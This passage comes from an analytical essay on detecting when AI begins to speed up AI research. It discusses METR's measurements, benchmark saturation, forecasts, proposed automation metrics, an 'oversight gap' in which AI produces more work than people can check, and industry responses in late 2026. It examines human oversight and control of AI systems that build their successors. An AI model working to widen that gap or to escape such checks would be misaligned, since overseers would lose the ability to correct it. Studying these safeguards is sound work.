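Two well-informed groups could plausibly see the same acceleration and still recommend opposite policies. The study also covered four extreme events, including a COVID-level disaster and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The exact numbers mean little, because the study had only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

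Greenblatt forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. This looks too low compared with METR's main estimate, but it may not have been wrong, because METR's lower figure for all developers implies an AI contribution of about 1.3, at the top of his range. Mowshowitz says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model reduced AI's expected effect on research before full automation, but the group reversed direction within a year. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress a great deal. Until then, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at only 50%. They based the new forecast mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

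So a group that follows the subject full time did get warning from partial automation. But the author with the earliest forecast went from expecting a little over two years of lead time to expecting about one. A government that had planned around the old forecast would have lost nearly half its preparation time in one update.

### Why the signals may fail

The acceleration is hard to see from outside because the best evidence for it comes from unreleased models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that companies run their AI on vastly more computing power than ordinary users can. A model the public can test may therefore do much more for the company that built it.

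By August, models were also scoring close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based evaluations. The company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before.

METR has tried to replace its tests before they saturate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

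These tasks are closer to the work that people may do last, so they are more likely to give early warning than another coding benchmark. But a score that stays at zero shows as little about progress as one that stays perfect. If AI's designs went from hopeless to almost useful over a year, the number of useful designs would stay at zero and might then rise quickly. Researchers could see the change coming if they graded how close each design was to being useful, or how much work it would take to fix.

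Long tasks are also expensive to test, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, then within a year METR will need tasks eight times as long. It would have to pay people to spend weeks on each task, or rely on estimates of how long the tasks would take.

Measures of researchers' speed have a different weakness. Many developers now run several AI agents at once, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that this complicates any measure based on the time per task. Suppose a developer supervises four agents for an hour and finishes four tasks that would each have taken an hour by hand. Timing each task from start to finish would show no speedup, although the developer got four times as much done.

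Signals can also overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with OpenAI's and Google's data on real research work, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Real work could lag the benchmarks by that much and still follow the same trend. If both measures doubled every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind, because 33-fold growth takes about five doublings. Naam argues, however, that the gap is widening, because the length of the tasks AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period for judging a trend. Still, someone who relied on benchmarks alone could raise the alarm years too early and might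 not be believed later.

### Better measures, and who would see them

Companies could record figures more closely tied to automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (March 2026), proposes more than a dozen metrics of how much of their AI research companies have automated, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. Some are simple, such as the number of researchers and how a company divides its computing power. Others take more effort, such as rechecking past decisions to see how many AI errors reviewers missed.

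Some of these metrics are directly relevant to the dispute about the last task, including the capital share, which is the fraction of R&D spending that does not go to people. In Jones's model of a laboratory, improvements in AI speed up research in proportion to this share. If r is 1.4 and the set of automated tasks stays fixed, progress starts to accelerate by itself once the share passes about 71%. An observer could in principle see this point approaching in a company's accounts.

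In practice the total would be misleading, because much of the spending on chips pays for experiments and training, and only the chips that run AI systems doing research count for this purpose. In their later paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately what they spend on people, on experiments and on running AI that does research.

How researchers spend their time could help reveal an approaching jump. If they spend more and more of it on a few tasks while finished AI work waits for them, those tasks are real bottlenecks, and automating them could speed up research a great deal. If projects get faster even after people have stopped doing most of the tasks, the remaining bottlenecks are weaker. Lists of what AI may do without permission could help show whether people remain a bottleneck only because the company chooses to keep them involved.

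*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also discusses the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more work than people can check, or by leaving them with less practical knowledge of the systems. It could also narrow the gap, since AI leaves detailed logs and can help check the work. The paper recommends reading the metrics together. For example, it would be especially worrying if AI were making more high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work.

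Companies may not want to publish such figures, so the authors suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the fast progress that governments need to know about. METR's estimate was already lower when it included all developers, and much faster progress at a single company would be even harder to see in an average with many slower ones.

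Voluntary reporting has so far been patchy. In September, Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposed that governments consider making reporting compulsory. They found that existing rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report. Under their proposal, companies would report the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of algorithmic progress and the severity of bottlenecks such as experiment compute. They would also report how they decide to use a new model more widely inside the company, and any incidents involving internal systems.

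The paper suggests closer oversight of frontier companies, with independent evaluators either testing a model before its developer uses it internally or working permanently inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Such access would have shortened the wait for METR's findings, which took eleven weeks of investigation and another week to publish. Data from several companies would also help to distinguish AI's effect from a one-off gain, such as that from reasoning models, because such gains reach different companies at different times.

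But the paper warns that new powers with badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. Better reporting also wouldn't narrow METR's error bars very much, because a few months of data on a handful of models will always leave a wide range of estimates.

### How much warning each view allows

How long the warning lasts depends partly on when progress doubles, which by Kwa's weights takes a labour uplift of about 3.5. The table shows how much of the work AI would be doing at that point under different assumptions, and how much longer it would take to reach 99% automation. The first two rows assume that the human share of the work keeps falling tenfold every 11 months, as Tadepalli's estimates imply. The third assumes that AI takes over another ten percentage points each quarter.

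| Assumptions | Share automated when progress doubles | Time from then to 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| AI work partly makes up for scarce human work (σ = 0.61, 99 times as much AI labour as human labour) | 40% | 20 months |
| Amdahl's law, AI 100 times faster than people, human share falls tenfold every 11 months | 72% | 16 months |
| Amdahl's law, AI 100 times faster than people, ten points a quarter | 72% | 8 months |
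| No substitution, and people can't change tasks | 100% | No warning |

These are illustrations, and they leave out the months it takes to measure a doubling. In the third row, a delay like the one at Anthropic would use up about half the warning.

The gradual view predicts the longest warning, with repeated chances to notice that progress is getting faster. The danger of gradual acceleration is that no single moment would seem to require action, because each increase would look like a modest continuation of the last, and people would get used to each new pace while still arguing about the previous one.

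On the sudden view, the uplift before full automation could do harm by reassuring people. In the third row, AI does half the work after five quarters. Research labour is then twice as productive, which by Kwa's weights makes AI progress less than one and a half times as fast. Fifteen months later, labour is 100 times as productive and progress is about 13 times as fast. Amdahl's law predicts a small speedup at 50% automation, so a sceptic who observed at that stage that AI had taken over half of all research and changed very little would be correct, but the observation would be no evidence about what would happen at 100%.

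In the last row, research does not speed up until AI takes over the final task, so a threshold based on acceleration would give no warning. People could still see the change coming if they tracked which tasks AI could do and how close it was to doing the rest. This is a good reason for a company to have a second threshold based on the human share, even though acceleration matters more for the outcome.

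If the bottleneck view is right, the doubling at Anthropic may be a false alarm. Progress would stay at roughly its new pace, or slow down again, because experiments were too scarce or people still had to connect the tasks. A widening gap between researchers' own speed and the pace of progress would be a sign of this. For example, if labour uplift went from 10 to 30 and models improved no faster than before, extra labour would evidently have stopped helping. False alarms do harm when people respond with drastic measures, and they make the next alarm less credible. Low-effort precautions that companies can reverse, such as closer monitoring and outside evaluation, make sense on all three views.

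### Responses in late 2026

Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind. According to Yang, the company said in the first amendment to its prospectus that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. Mowshowitz had expected companies to change their thresholds after crossing them. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which counts in its favour, but the policy may still change.

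Anthropic has incentives not to slow down on its own. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's original prospectus accepted evaluators working inside the company and committed it to slowing down only if the whole industry did. The prospectus also told investors that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop in which AI builds better AI. A company in that position can detect an acceleration and publish the evidence, yet still not act on it alone.

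OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. They suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Because the limits concern the level of capability and not its rate of improvement, nobody would have to prove that progress had accelerated or that AI was the cause.

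Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. METR had decided against perplexity in its 2025 pilot study because it does not capture improvements from post-training, such as those behind reasoning models. This is a serious flaw, since reasoning models brought one of the largest accelerations measured so far.

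Even with a better measure, the timing of the test would matter. Companies use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a model tested only at release may already have helped build its successor. Limits on capability would have to apply before internal use, which is when Chan and colleagues want independent evaluators to test each model.
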